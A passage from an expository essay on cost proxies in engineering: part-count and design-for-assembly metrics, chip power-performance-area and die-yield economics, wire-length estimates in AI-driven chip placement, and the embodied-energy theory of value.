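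| Locomotive component | Several joined pieces to one casting | 1,384 seconds to none | $84 to $25 |

Assembling the cylinder base cost only $2.98, about 2% of the total, yet the redesign saved more than $76, nearly all of it by replacing several machined pieces with one casting. Rapoza (2016), in *Countering Old-School Views on Design*, puts the typical split of product cost at 72% parts, 24% overhead and 4% direct labour, and argues that the largest savings from design for assembly come from making the parts. Minimising a spacecraft's mass can reduce cost because launch can dominate the total. Minimising part count can work for a different reason. Assembly labour is a small cost, but a design that takes little assembly also tends to have parts that are cheaper to make.

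One of Boothroyd's own designs is an exception to that tendency. An intermediate version of the sheet-metal assembly had eight parts instead of 24, with four screws going into threaded holes in the base. Drilling and threading the holes cost more than leaving out the other fasteners saved. The product still became cheaper, but only because assembly took much less labour, and with very low wages it could have become more expensive.

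The index is also a poor way to compare different products, because a design that needs more moving parts has a higher minimum part count, which raises its index. Epson's MX80 printer had 152 parts and took 1,866 seconds to assemble, while IBM's ProPrinter, a redesign that used snap fits throughout, had 32 parts and took 170 seconds. Dewhurst and Meeker report minimum counts of 41 for the Epson and 29 for the IBM, which give indices of 6.4 and 50. With IBM's minimum of 29, the Epson's index would be only 4.6. Devenish therefore advises users to keep the minimum the same when they compare versions of one product.

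Dewhurst and Meeker also cite a company survey of 119 published case studies, which found an average of 54% fewer parts and 50% lower total cost. Reductions in both are believable, but the averages are probably higher than a typical project achieves, because companies rarely publish redesigns that failed. Many of the costs are also estimates from software the company sells.

Rapoza, who works for the same seller, compares the software's estimate with an actual cost. A maker of heavy equipment had a rear lamp assembly with 37 parts that took 13 minutes to put together, and the software's estimate of $88 was within 10% of what the maker paid. The maker's own redesign cut the cost to $42 by using thinner steel and removing the lamp's guard and rubber mounts, but restoring the guard and mounts would raise it to just over $60. Rapoza's team built the bracket and guard into the casting of a nearby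 transmission cover, a design that kept the guard and mounts and cost $48. The maker's designer had rejected this idea as too expensive before seeing the estimates.

### Tooling, scrap and time

The cylinder base also shows that the savings from using fewer parts depend on volume. The casting needs about $3,000 of tooling, which Boothroyd spreads over 1,000 units. Each casting otherwise costs $45, plus $3.87 for machining. If those figures held for smaller orders, the casting would be cheaper than the bolted version only for orders of at least 38 units. In an order of ten, the casting, which has the fewest parts, would cost $349 per unit, 172% more than the bolted version at $128.

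Complicated parts don't always need more expensive tooling. In its slides, Boothroyd Dewhurst criticises an old guideline to split a complex bent sheet-metal part into two simple ones. For a run of 100,000, tooling costs 9.2 cents a piece for the single part and 11.9 cents for the two simple parts. The single part wastes more metal, but its total cost is 68 cents, compared with $1.05 for the two simple parts.

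However, tools for complex parts can take a long time to make. *Including the Value of Time in Design-for-Manufacturing Decision Making* (Ulrich, Sartorius and colleagues, 1993) models the trade-off between lower unit cost and longer development, using Polaroid cameras as its example. A company that expects to lose sales by launching late may do better with a design that has more parts but can go into production sooner.

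Tesla replaced some 70 pieces in the rear underbody of its Model Y with a single large aluminium casting. This removes much of the welding and handling, but it needs an enormous press and an expensive die, and repairing damage to one corner may require cutting into or replacing a much larger piece.

Scrap can rise too. Suppose ten separate pieces cost $10 each and 1% of them come out faulty, so the factory loses about $1 of material and work per car. If a single $100 casting has ten regions, each with the same 1% chance of an unrepairable fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is

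1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

and the factory loses about $9.60 per car, less whatever it recovers by melting the metal down.

Location matters as well as volume. Fuchs, Field and colleagues (2011) found in *Plastic cars in China* that differences in manufacturing between the United States and China affect whether car bodies made of polymer composites can compete. Rapoza mentions a sewing-machine maker whose engineers ignored design for assembly because their Chinese assembly labor was cheap. Rapoza thinks they were wrong, since most of the savings come from the parts. That may well be true, but the engineers would need part costs to find out.

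### Printing many parts as one

3D printing builds a part layer by layer without dedicated tools, so a factory can merge pieces that no mould or cutting tool could make as one. The standard example is the fuel nozzle in the LEAP jet engine, made by General Electric's joint venture CFM. According to General Electric's figures, reported in *Additive Manufacturing in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Knofius, 2018), printing reduced the nozzle from 18 parts to one, made it 25% lighter and gave it an estimated five times the working life. General Electric also claimed that the new engine saves about $3 million a year per aircraft, but that figure compares whole engines, so it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from the nozzle.

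Part count can leave out a lot of work, because many manufacturing steps don't add a part. A single printed metal part may need workers to remove supports, treat the metal to relieve stress and finish the surface. Pores in the metal can also start cracks, and quality checks take more time.

Knofius also measured how merging parts affects the cost of keeping expensive equipment running. In 196,000 simulated cases, a company could stock either the separate pieces of a component or one printed part that did the same job. Both options had to meet the same availability target, and the cost included replacements and the money tied up in spare parts. Knofius varied the price, failure rate and delivery time of the printed part relative to those of the assembly.

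| Parts merged into one | Share of cases in which the printed part was cheaper |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 6 | 4% |

The more a redesign reduced the part count, the more likely it was to raise the total cost. Suppose a component consists of six $1,000 pieces that fail equally often. When one fails, replacing it costs $1,000. If the six pieces are printed as one $6,000 part, each failure costs $6,000. To keep spending on replacements the same, the printed part would have to fail a sixth as often as the six pieces combined, or cost half as much and fail a third as often.

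Fast delivery, which advocates of 3D printing often emphasise, helped the printed part much less than a low price or a low failure rate did. Even when the printed part arrived in a twentieth of the time, it was cheaper in only 20% of cases. In another 270,000 cases, where a workshop could repair the component by replacing a sub-part, the separate design did best when repairs were quick and cheap.

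These percentages depend on the ranges Knofius chose to simulate, so they don't show how often merging parts is a mistake in industry. The model also leaves out operating savings such as fuel, which account for much of the financial benefit of a lighter airliner nozzle. But the mechanism applies to any product whose owner would otherwise replace one broken piece.

### Eight screws or eight brackets

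A part count treats eight identical screws and eight different brackets as equal. Both take eight operations to fit, but the screws need one drawing, one supplier and one bin, while the brackets need eight of each. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Boothroyd & Dewhurst complexity factor* therefore counts part types, parts and the interfaces between parts separately. Like a part count, the factor is useful only for comparing alternatives.

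Some newer design software is meant to reduce the number of different things a factory has to make, which can leave the number of parts unchanged. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) describes a method for finding a limited set of shared designs that can serve many mechanisms.

### Optimizers that count

Part count is an awkward objective for a design optimizer because many optimizers work by making small changes to a design and following the slope of the result. Making a beam 1% thinner reduces its mass slightly, so mass gives the optimizer a slope to follow. Part count stays at, say, 12 until a part is removed completely, so it gives no slope.

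*OAT3D* (2026) notes that conventional topology optimization, in which software decides where in a space to put material, can limit the size of features but can't aim for a particular number of joints without special techniques. OAT3D is a generative model that proposes structures, and a designer can ask it for a version with more or fewer joints. *TopoCtrl* (2026) edits a structure that has already been optimized, for example to limit how many members meet at any joint to three, four or five. Both let the designer choose the count, but neither determines how many joints are worth having.

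*Component Influence-Driven Fastener Reduction for Robotic Disassemblability-Aware Design Simplification* (2026) describes a method for finding the screws that, if eliminated from a design, would most help a robot take the product apart. Across seven products, removing the suggested fasteners shortened the robot's travel by 165 to 1,675 millimetres. On six of the seven, the method freed up the structure at least as much as removing three fasteners at random. Removing a screw and merging the pieces it held together both lower the part count, but the first can make a product easier to repair and the second can make repair impossible.

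*End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) automates more of the original method. Its software starts from the shapes of the components alone, works out an order of assembly, chooses the tools and suggests changes that would make the product easier to build. It measures success by the assembly time those changes save, so neither its input nor its objective includes a price.

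## Power, performance and area in chip design

Chip designers usually judge a design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Power is the electricity the chip draws, in watts. Performance is the chip's speed, measured as a clock rate or in operations per second. Area is the size, in square millimetres, of the die, the rectangle of silicon that holds the circuit. Design software can estimate all three before the chip is made.

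Power stands for the cost of electricity and cooling, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A chip that draws one watt all year uses 8.76 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 70 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data centre also has to buy equipment to deliver that watt and remove its heat. Area stands for the cost of silicon, because the factory charges by the wafer, a thin disc on which it makes many dies at once. Performance determines how many chips a job needs, so engineers often compare power and hardware cost per unit of performance.

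### The cost of a working die

The usual formula for silicon cost is

cost per working die = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield)

where yield is the share of dies that work. A larger die costs more because fewer fit on a wafer. It also wastes more space around the wafer's curved edge, and it is more likely to contain a defect. Engineers often approximate these effects with

dies per wafer ≈ π·d² / (4·A) − π·d / √(2·A)

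yield ≈ e^(−D·A)

where d is the wafer's diameter, A the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area.

Chip manufacturing processes are named after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts the price of a 300 mm wafer on a 28 nm process at $7,600. The table uses that price and an assumed defect density of one per 1,000 mm².

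| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 640 | 90% | $13 |
| 200 mm² | 306 | 82% | $30 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | $79 |
| 800 mm² | 64 | 45% | $264 |

A die with eight times the area costs 20 times as much. Minimising area still gives the cheapest die in this table, because cost always rises with area. But a designer who has to trade area against power cannot use one exchange rate for both small and large dies, because an extra square millimetre costs about 17 cents between 100 and 200 mm² and about 46 cents between 400 and 800 mm².

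Two dies made on the same process can have very different costs per square millimetre. Khazraee and colleagues list a 540 mm² Bitcoin-mining chip at $66 and a 298 mm² deep-learning chip at $61, so the Bitcoin chip is 81% larger but only 8% more expensive. This is probably because the Bitcoin chip contains 769 small identical units, so a defect ruins one unit and the rest of the chip still works. The deep-learning chip has four large units, and a defect in any of them does much more damage.

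### Three voltages for one video server

In *ASIC clouds*, Taylor, Vega and colleagues (2020) studied data centres filled with application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for a single task. One of the tasks they studied was video transcoding, which converts video from one format to another. Their software tried every combination of chip size, number of chips, memory and voltage, and worked out each server's hardware cost and power per unit of work. It then calculated the total cost of ownership, including electricity, power delivery inside the building, land and interest.

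The energy that a circuit uses for each operation rises with the square of the voltage. But a higher voltage also makes transistors switch faster, so each square millimetre of silicon does more work per second. A low-voltage server therefore uses less electricity but needs more silicon for the same work.

| What the server minimises | Voltage | Memory chips in each row |
|---|---|---|
| Power per unit of work | 0.54 V | 24 |
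| Total cost of ownership | 0.75 V | 30 |
| Hardware cost per unit of work | 1.34 V | 36 |

The server with the cheapest hardware runs its chips at 1.34 V, where each logic operation uses about six times as much energy as at 0.54 V. It needs the higher voltage because it holds as much memory as possible, and the chips have to run fast to keep up with that memory. All three servers are on the Pareto front, so the choice among them depends on how much extra hardware spending is justified to save a watt.

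The figures in the *Moonwalk* tables, which come from the same method, closely fit a simple formula:

ownership cost = $3.96 × watts + $1.12 × dollars of hardware

A watt therefore adds as much to ownership cost as about $3.54 of hardware. In one of the study's comparisons, the choice of chip depends on that ratio. For a given amount of Litecoin mining, an ordinary graphics card needs about $635 of hardware and 452 W, while a custom chip on an old 250 nm process needs $1,203 and 220 W. The custom chip has the lower ownership cost, $2,214 against $2,500. If the cost of supplying a watt fell by 31%, from $3.96 to $2.73, the two would tie, and below that the graphics card would cost less to own.

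### Why an older process can be cheaper

Power, hardware cost and their price ratio leave out the cost of designing the chip. Engineers call this non-recurring engineering cost, because a company pays it once however many chips it makes. It covers salaries, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, and masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon. Khazraee and colleagues estimated that in late 2016 a set of masks cost $105,000 for a 180 nm process and $5.7 million for a 16 nm process, the newest they considered. A licence for the block that connects a chip to fast memory cost $150,000 at 130 nm and $750,000 at 16 nm.

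For video transcoding, the 16 nm chip is far better than the 180 nm chip on every physical measure. To process a thousand frames a second, it needs 6.4 W rather than 523 W, and about a thousandth of the silicon. The table shows development cost plus ownership cost, calculated from the study's figures, for jobs of three sizes, where size is what the job would cost on ordinary processors.

| Cost on ordinary processors | 180 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm | Cost penalty of choosing 16 nm |
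|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $2.4m | $3.2m | $5.0m | $10.1m | 316% |
| $1 billion | $7.8m | $3.5m | $5.1m | $10.2m | 188% |
| $30 billion | $169.6m | $13.7m | $8.0m | $11.9m | 49% |

On the $30 million job, running costs at 16 nm are less than $2,000, and almost all of the total cost is development. The 180 nm chip costs much more to run, but the job is too small for that to matter. By these figures, 16 nm becomes the cheapest process for transcoding only when the job would cost more than about $127 billion on ordinary processors. An engineer who compared the chips by power, performance and area would always pick 16 nm, because none of those targets depends on how many chips the company will use.

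Taylor and colleagues turned the same trade-off into a rule of thumb. Suppose a job costs T on existing hardware, a custom chip divides that cost by s, and developing the chip costs N. The custom chip saves money if

N + T/s < T

If T is twice N, the chip breaks even when it halves the running cost. If T is ten times N, cutting the running cost by a little over 10% is enough. Very large efficiency gains are therefore often unnecessary, and the researchers suggest giving up some efficiency by using an older process with cheaper masks. With hindsight, they recommended aiming for an eightfold reduction in running cost, to leave a margin in case the chip falls short of expectations and to allow for improvements in ordinary processors during its development.

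The dollar figures are about a decade old, and processes have since become much more expensive to design for. That probably strengthens the case against using the newest process for a small job, although large AI companies now have jobs big enough to justify it.

### Cost as a fourth target

Some newer design tools include manufacturing cost directly. This is especially useful for chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer assembles into one package to do the work of a single large die. In the earlier table, four 200 mm² dies cost $121 in total, while one 800 mm² die costs $264. But assembling chiplets costs money, some assemblies fail, and the links between dies use extra area and power.

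Graening, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *ChipletPart*, calculate the cost of a system as

cost = (assembly cost + Σ die cost / die yield) / assembly yield + development cost / number made

Suppose assembling chiplets costs $40 and succeeds 95% of the time, while packaging a single die costs $15 and succeeds 99% of the time. Excluding development costs, the four-chiplet system costs $170, 40% less than the $282 for a single 800 mm² die. For a system half the size, two 200 mm² chiplets cost $106, 11% more than the $95 for a single 400 mm² die.

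Older partitioning software minimises the number of connections between the pieces. This number is a reasonable physical proxy for the cost of communication, but it leaves out yield and packaging. Graening and colleagues found that their cost-driven tool produced systems that were 20% cheaper on average than the connection-minimising designs. Many of those designs were impossible to lay out, because links between chiplets only work over short distances. The tool can also choose a different manufacturing process for each chiplet, which cut costs by up to 43% compared with using one process throughout.

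The optimizer in ChipletPart proposes a way to divide the system, and a separate model returns the cost, so the optimizer doesn't need information about what makes a design expensive. Users can change the cost model's settings, such as defect rates and assembly costs, in a configuration file.

Wu, Arora and Chhabria (2026), in *CHICO-Agent*, gave a similar search to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A lead agent reads the results so far and writes 100 plans, 100 other agents test them, and their findings go into a shared file that the lead agent reads before the next round. The agents look for the system with the lowest score:

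score = α·energy + β·area + γ·latency + θ·manufacturing cost

Latency is the time the system takes to finish a job. Wu and colleagues divide each quantity by its median across 10,000 possible systems, which removes the units. They then weight the quantities differently for different products.

| Weight on | Wearable | Mobile | Automotive | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost (θ) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
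| Energy (α) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Area (β) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Latency (γ) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

In the mobile product, an energy saving of 1% of the median is worth a rise in manufacturing cost of 8% of the median, so the weights act as implicit prices. Area here means the space the system takes up, which matters in a watch regardless of what silicon costs.

The agents chose different hardware when the weights changed. For one part of an image-recognition model, their best design was a single ordinary chip with standard memory under the automotive and balanced weights. Under the mobile weights it was four stacked chiplets with fast, expensive memory, and under the wearable weights it was six. This pattern didn't hold when the same part of the model handled one image at a time. The agents then chose six stacked chiplets for the automotive product and a single chip for the mobile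 one, presumably because the automotive weights also reward speed.

The agents found a lower score than simulated annealing, a standard method of random search, in 20 of 24 cases. The comparison was demanding because Wu and colleagues tried 390 annealing settings for each case and kept the best result. But the agents took longer in 22 of the 24 cases, sometimes an hour or more when annealing took under a minute. They also did worse than annealing in two of the six cases with equal weights, and Wu and colleagues think these weights gave the language model too little direction.

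### Estimated wire length

Once a team has settled the circuit, the process and the die size, it has to decide where to place the components. Placement software arranges macros (large blocks such as memories) and standard cells (small logic gates, which are far more numerous). The software is usually designed to keep wires short, because signals take longer and use more energy on long wires.

The actual length of the wires is unknown until routing software draws them, so placement software estimates it. For each group of points that a wire must connect, it finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds the rectangle's width to its height. *BBOPlace-Bench* (Xue, Chen et al., 2025) gives an example with two groups, one in a 4 by 5 rectangle and one in a 5 by 5 rectangle, for a total estimate of 9 + 10 = 19.

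Many AI systems simplify further and count only the connections between macros. They can then score a layout as soon as the macros are in place, without arranging hundreds of thousands of cells. The wire length between macros is a proxy for the length of the finished wires. That length is a proxy for delay and power, which are in turn proxies for money.

Xue and colleagues state that the wire-length estimate correlates closely with timing and power, which is the usual justification for using it. Results published before and after their paper give good reason to doubt this claim.

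In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) used six AI placement methods on 20 circuits, took the resulting layouts through every remaining step of chip design, and compared the results with those of OpenROAD, a free set of chip design tools. One of their measures was slack, the time left over when a signal arrives. If a signal has 1.00 nanoseconds to reach its destination and takes 1.05, its slack is −0.05 nanoseconds and the chip can't run reliably at its intended speed. The total timing violation is the sum of all the negative slacks. The table shows results for four of the methods relative to OpenROAD's, which are set to 1.00. Lower numbers are better.

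| Method | Block-level wire length | Finished wire length | Total timing violation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA (evolutionary search) | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| ChiPFormer (learned from earlier layouts) | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| AutoDMP (automatic tuning of a placement tool) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| MaskPlace (reinforcement learning) | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

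WireMask-EA cut block-level wire length by 35%, but its final wire length was 10% longer than OpenROAD's. MaskPlace had by far the worst block-level wire length but the smallest total timing violation. None of the six methods beat OpenROAD on all three of power, timing and area.

Wang and colleagues found that the full estimate, which includes the standard cells, predicted finished wire length very well, but finished wire length was only weakly related to timing. On one processor design, AutoDMP shortened the wires by 17% but made the worst timing violation about twice as bad. The software had inserted fewer buffers, the small circuits that strengthen a signal, which reduced the chip's area and power but also made it slower.

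### What predicts the finished chip

In *EGGPlacer*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of their own placement system on 20 circuits. The rank correlation between block-level and finished wire length was −0.47, where 1 means the two measures rank designs in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Layouts with shorter wires at block level tended to have longer wires when finished.

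Zhou and colleagues first divided each measurement by the average for the same circuit. Otherwise the two measures would have appeared to agree, because larger circuits have more wire of every kind, just as larger spacecraft have more mass and cost more.

The negative correlation has a plausible physical cause. One version of the system accounted for where the standard cells would go and spread the macros out to leave room for them. Its block-level wire length was 42% higher than the basic version's, but its finished wires were 6% shorter. Zhou and colleagues caution that the result comes from versions of one system and may not apply to others, but their comparison with five outside systems shows a similar pattern. The table gives averages relative to EGGPlacer.

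| System | Block-level wire length | Finished wire length |
|---|---|---|
| ChipDiffusion | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| EfficientPlace | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| FlowPlace | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| EGGPlacer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RollPlace | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The full estimate did much better, but its accuracy depended on which program arranged the standard cells. Its rank correlation with finished wire length was 0.92 when Zhou and colleagues used the same program that would complete the chip, and 0.66 when they used a different one.

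Timing is harder to predict than wire length. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and took all 200 through the full design process. At each stage they ranked the layouts using the information available then, and compared that ranking with the final ranking by worst timing violation.

| Information used | Average rank correlation with final timing | Time per layout |
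|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length | −0.03 | Under 0.01 hours |
| Timing estimate before the clock wiring | 0.05 | 0.08 hours |
| Timing estimate after the clock wiring | 0.38 | 0.14 hours |
| Timing estimate after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 hours |
| Finished layout | 1 by definition | 3.7 hours |

Global routing plans the approximate path of each wire. Before that stage, the software must estimate how far signals will travel around crowded parts of the chip. The estimate after global routing takes 12 minutes per layout and mostly matches the final order of the layouts. All 200 layouts came from one placement program with different settings, so the exact correlations might differ for other programs.

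Chen and Han used this finding to improve the objective of DREAMPlace, a widely used placement program. They trained a neural network on 5,000 layouts of ten circuits to predict timing after global routing, and added its prediction to the objective. On five circuits that weren't in the training data, the worst timing violation was on average 22% smaller than with OpenROAD's placement program, and the total violation was 51% smaller. Power was within 2% of OpenROAD's. Without the added prediction, DREAMPlace had the lowest estimated wire length of the methods they compared and the worst timing.

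The learned objective also has weaknesses that an optimizer can exploit. When Chen and Han kept adjusting one layout to improve its predicted timing, its real timing improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, because the layout had become unlike anything in the training data. They limit this problem by stopping after 30 steps and keeping the layout with the best predicted timing. Martins and Ning describe the same danger for hand-written formulas.

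### What placement systems achieve without prices

None of these placement systems uses a price. EGGPlacer's objective combines wire length, overlap between blocks and temperature. Its main network is small by current standards, with about 556,000 parameters, and was trained on 40,000 artificial circuits. Its layouts had 2.2% shorter finished wires and a 4.9% smaller rise in peak temperature than those of the best outside system on each measure. It took about 95 seconds per circuit, while RollPlace, its closest rival on wire length, took almost two and a half hours.

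General-purpose models can also help with placement. *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini, a model that reads both images and text, to suggest a region for each large block, based on pictures of earlier layouts and their wire-length scores. An existing placement program then worked out the exact positions. With 2,000 attempts per circuit, which needed 125 calls to the model, this method shortened ChiPFormer's wire length on nine of ten circuits, by more than 32% in the best case. It shortened DREAMPlace's on all eight circuits tested, by up to 4.4%. The instructions contained sizes, positions and scores but no costs, although Gemini's training data certainly included text about money. These gains are in estimated wire length, including the standard cells, so by Chen and Han's results they are a poor guide to whether the chips would run faster.

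Placement suits physical objectives because most of the expensive decisions are made before it begins. In Chen and Han's experiments, the area was fixed before placement, and power varied by less than 2% between layouts of the same circuit. The layouts differed mainly in timing, so an optimizer could ignore everything else with little loss. The people who set up the task had already chosen the process, die size and target speed. They could also respond to a timing violation by running the chip more slowly. Whether that is better than paying for more design work depends on what customers will pay for speed.

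## Embodied energy as a measure of what things cost

Embodied energy is a more ambitious proxy for cost than wire length on a chip, which stands in for a few costs after the design team has settled the rest. Everything takes energy to make, so the energy used by a product's maker and all of the maker's suppliers might measure the product's whole cost, whether it is a bridge or a haircut. Some researchers have argued for an energy theory of value, which holds that prices across an economy are roughly proportional to embodied energy.

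### Process by process, or industry by industry

To estimate the embodied energy of a steel beam by process analysis, an analyst adds up the fuel and electricity used at the steelworks, at the iron mine and by the lorries in between. Dixit, Lavy and Abdagiri explain in *The Relationship of Embodied Energy and Cost of Buildings and Building Materials* that researchers regard this as the more accurate method because it uses records from real factories and building sites. But nobody has records for every step. The mine's diggers contain steel too, and the factory that built them also bought machines. The analyst has to stop somewhere, so the total comes out too low.

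Input-output analysis starts from national tables that show how much each industry buys from every other. It leaves no supplier out, but the tables are in money, and converting money to energy requires prices. The method also assigns every product of an industry the same energy per dollar, so if one merchant sells a beam for $500 and another sells an identical beam for $1,000, it assigns the second beam twice as much energy.

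Some studies of buildings combine process data with input-output figures. *The Inherent Building Energy-Cost Relationship*, by Langston and Langston, does this for 30 buildings in Melbourne. Process data covered an average of 42% of the embodied energy, and input-output figures supplied the rest.

### Two industries solved by hand

The input-output method rests on a balance. The energy that goes into an industry, directly and inside the things it buys, has to equal the energy embodied in what it sells. If each industry makes one product, then for industry j

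E_j + Σ ε_i · U_ij = ε_j · X_j

where E_j is the energy that industry j takes directly from nature, U_ij is what it spends on the products of industry i, X_j is the value of its output, and each ε is an energy intensity, the embodied energy per dollar of a product.

Suppose an economy has only coal mines and factories. The mines dig up coal containing 950 megajoules (MJ), sell it for $100, and buy $20 of goods from the factories. The factories sell $200 of goods and buy $50 of coal. With c for the energy per dollar of coal and g for the energy per dollar of goods, the balances are

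950 + 20g = 100c

50c = 200g

Substituting g = c/4 from the second equation into the first gives 950 + 5c = 100c, so c is 10 MJ per dollar and g is 2.5 MJ per dollar. Buyers outside the two industries take the remaining $50 of coal and $180 of goods, which embody 500 + 450 = 950 MJ, all the energy that came out of the ground.

This calculation treats labour as if it took no energy. To include it, an analyst can add households as a third industry, which sells work and buys whatever the workers consume. Suppose the mines pay $30 in wages and the factories $120, and the workers spend $30 on coal and $120 on goods. With h for the energy per dollar of wages, the balances become

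950 + 20g + 30h = 100c

50c + 120h = 200g

30c + 120g = 150h

With labour included, embodied energy is about 15.2 MJ per dollar for coal, 10.8 for goods and 11.7 for labour. A dollar of coal embodies only 1.4 times as much energy as a dollar of goods, compared with four times as much when labour was left out. Including labour therefore makes embodied energy much closer to proportional to price, although nothing about the mines or the factories has changed.

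### Energy and dollars across the US economy

In a 1980 paper in *Science*, Robert Costanza added labour, government and the energy of sunlight to a model of the US economy. He later recalled in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future* that there was almost no correlation between an industry's embodied energy and the dollar value of its output without these additions, but that the R² was 0.85 to 0.98 with them.

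Robert Herendeen, who had helped develop the energy version of input-output analysis, challenged the result, and he and Costanza then tested it together. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984), they used tables for 1963, 1967 and 1972 that divided the economy into 87 sectors, including households and government. They counted fossil fuels, hydroelectricity and nuclear power, but not sunlight.

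The analysis also requires a choice about where energy enters the economy. In one version, all the energy enters through five energy industries, such as coal mining and electricity. In the other, it enters where it is finally used, so a steelworks takes in the energy of the coal it burns. The table gives R² for 1967, and the results for the other two years are very similar.

| Sectors compared | Energy counted where it is used | Energy counted at the energy industries |
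|---|---|---|
| All 87 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Without households and government | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Also without the five energy industries | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Households and government are far larger than any other sector and pull the fitted line towards them, so 0.87 is a fairer summary than 0.98.

The 0.25 comes from the energy industries. When the model counts energy at its source, a dollar of coal in 1967 embodied about 39 times as much energy as a dollar of food. Costanza and Herendeen reply that an energy industry should count as a carrier that moves energy from nature to its users. Input-output tables already treat railways similarly, as sellers of transport rather than buyers of the freight they haul. This accounting choice is reasonable, but without it the energy theory of value predicts the price of energy itself very badly.

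The wide range of sector sizes also makes the correlation look stronger than it is, as it does for the mass and cost of spacecraft. Dividing energy by dollar output removes the effect of size. With labour and government included, energy per dollar still had a standard deviation of 64% of its mean across sectors. A dollar of 1967 output, measured at 1972 prices, embodied about 33 MJ in real estate, 100 MJ in food, 366 MJ in chemicals and 559 MJ in paving materials. Setting prices by energy would make paving materials 17 times as expensive relative to real estate as they actually were.

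### Does adding labour create the agreement?

Critics called the result an artefact. Every industry pays wages, typically 30 to 50% of its costs, so counting labour as an energy input gives every product a large component in common. Energy per dollar then varies less between products, as in the example with the mines and factories.

Costanza and Herendeen responded by running the 1967 model with several invented wage patterns. If any large labour input would produce agreement between energy and dollars, these patterns should produce it too. In the "mirror image" pattern, an industry that actually spends ten percentage points more than average on labour is treated as spending ten points less than average.

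| Pattern of labour costs | R² | Variation in energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No labour | 0.39 | 102% |
| Actual | 0.87 | 64% |
| Proportional to value added | 0.83 | 65% |
| Same share of costs in every industry | 0.46 | 97% |
| Mirror image | 0.01 | 122% |

Giving every industry the same share of labour hardly improved the correlation, and the mirror image eliminated it. The critics' argument therefore does not hold in general, although adding labour can have the effect they described, as it does in the small example.

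A result that Herendeen had already proved helps explain the real pattern. Once wages and taxes pass through the model, the only money still entering from outside is property income, mainly profits, interest and rent. Every dollar of a product's price then traces back to property income somewhere in its supply chain, just as every joule traces back to fuel. Energy per dollar is the same for all products exactly when each industry's direct energy use is proportional to its property income. In the US data the two were fairly closely related, probably because industries with a lot of heavy equipment both burn more fuel and pay more to the equipment's owners. This relationship might not hold in an economy with more electronics and fewer blast furnaces than the US had in the 1960s.

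The estimate of labour's energy also depends on money. The model calculates the energy embodied in work from household spending and assigns 84 MJ to every dollar of wages. A surgeon who earns ten times as much as a porter is therefore assigned ten times as much energy per year, regardless of how much food or fuel either uses. An engineer who uses these figures to avoid prices is still relying on wages without realising it.

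Costanza and Herendeen accept that one objection to treating households as an industry is philosophical. The treatment makes a family's holiday an input to next year's work, when most people would call it a reason for working. They think it suits measuring past energy costs better than forecasting them, since people have already chosen what to consume. They also limit their claim to large groups of goods and services, comparing it to the gas laws, which describe huge numbers of molecules but not individual ones.

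### Other scarce inputs

Economists objected more broadly that energy is only one of several inputs, and prices have to reflect all of them. Costanza associates this objection with a 1982 critique by D. A. Huettner. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a pioneer in applying thermodynamics to economics, also rejected the energy theory of value, partly because usable materials are scarce too.

Suppose a tonne of wheat takes 4 gigajoules (GJ, or thousands of megajoules) of energy and 0.15 hectares of land, while a tonne of greenhouse tomatoes takes 20 GJ and 0.003 hectares. The tomatoes take five times as much energy and the wheat takes 50 times as much land, so which one ranks higher depends on whether we measure embodied energy or embodied land. Both figures are correct, but a buyer comparing the two foods needs to know how much energy a hectare is worth, which tables of energy use don't show.

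Hannon, Costanza and Herendeen (1986), in *Measures of Energy Cost and Value in Ecosystems*, give the conditions under which energy cost would equal price. Energy has to be the only input from outside the system, each process has to use its inputs in fixed proportions at any scale, and no process may make two products, as a sheep makes wool and mutton. Equipment made in earlier years also needs an allowance for interest or replacement. These conditions might roughly describe a pond, where sunlight is the only thing coming in. Hannon and colleagues concede that a system with several inputs that nobody produces has several possible sets of prices, one for each input. Economists usually view an economy as this kind of system.

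Costanza replies that energy is special because land, labour and capital all need it, as well as one another, and because almost nothing else enters or leaves the planet. That may matter for questions about the limits to growth, but it doesn't help a builder who needs a site this year. Real estate has among the lowest energy per dollar in the 1967 figures, probably because rent pays partly for location, which takes no fuel to produce. Similarly, whisky aged for 20 years sells for more than whisky aged for five, though the extra years in the cask take little energy.

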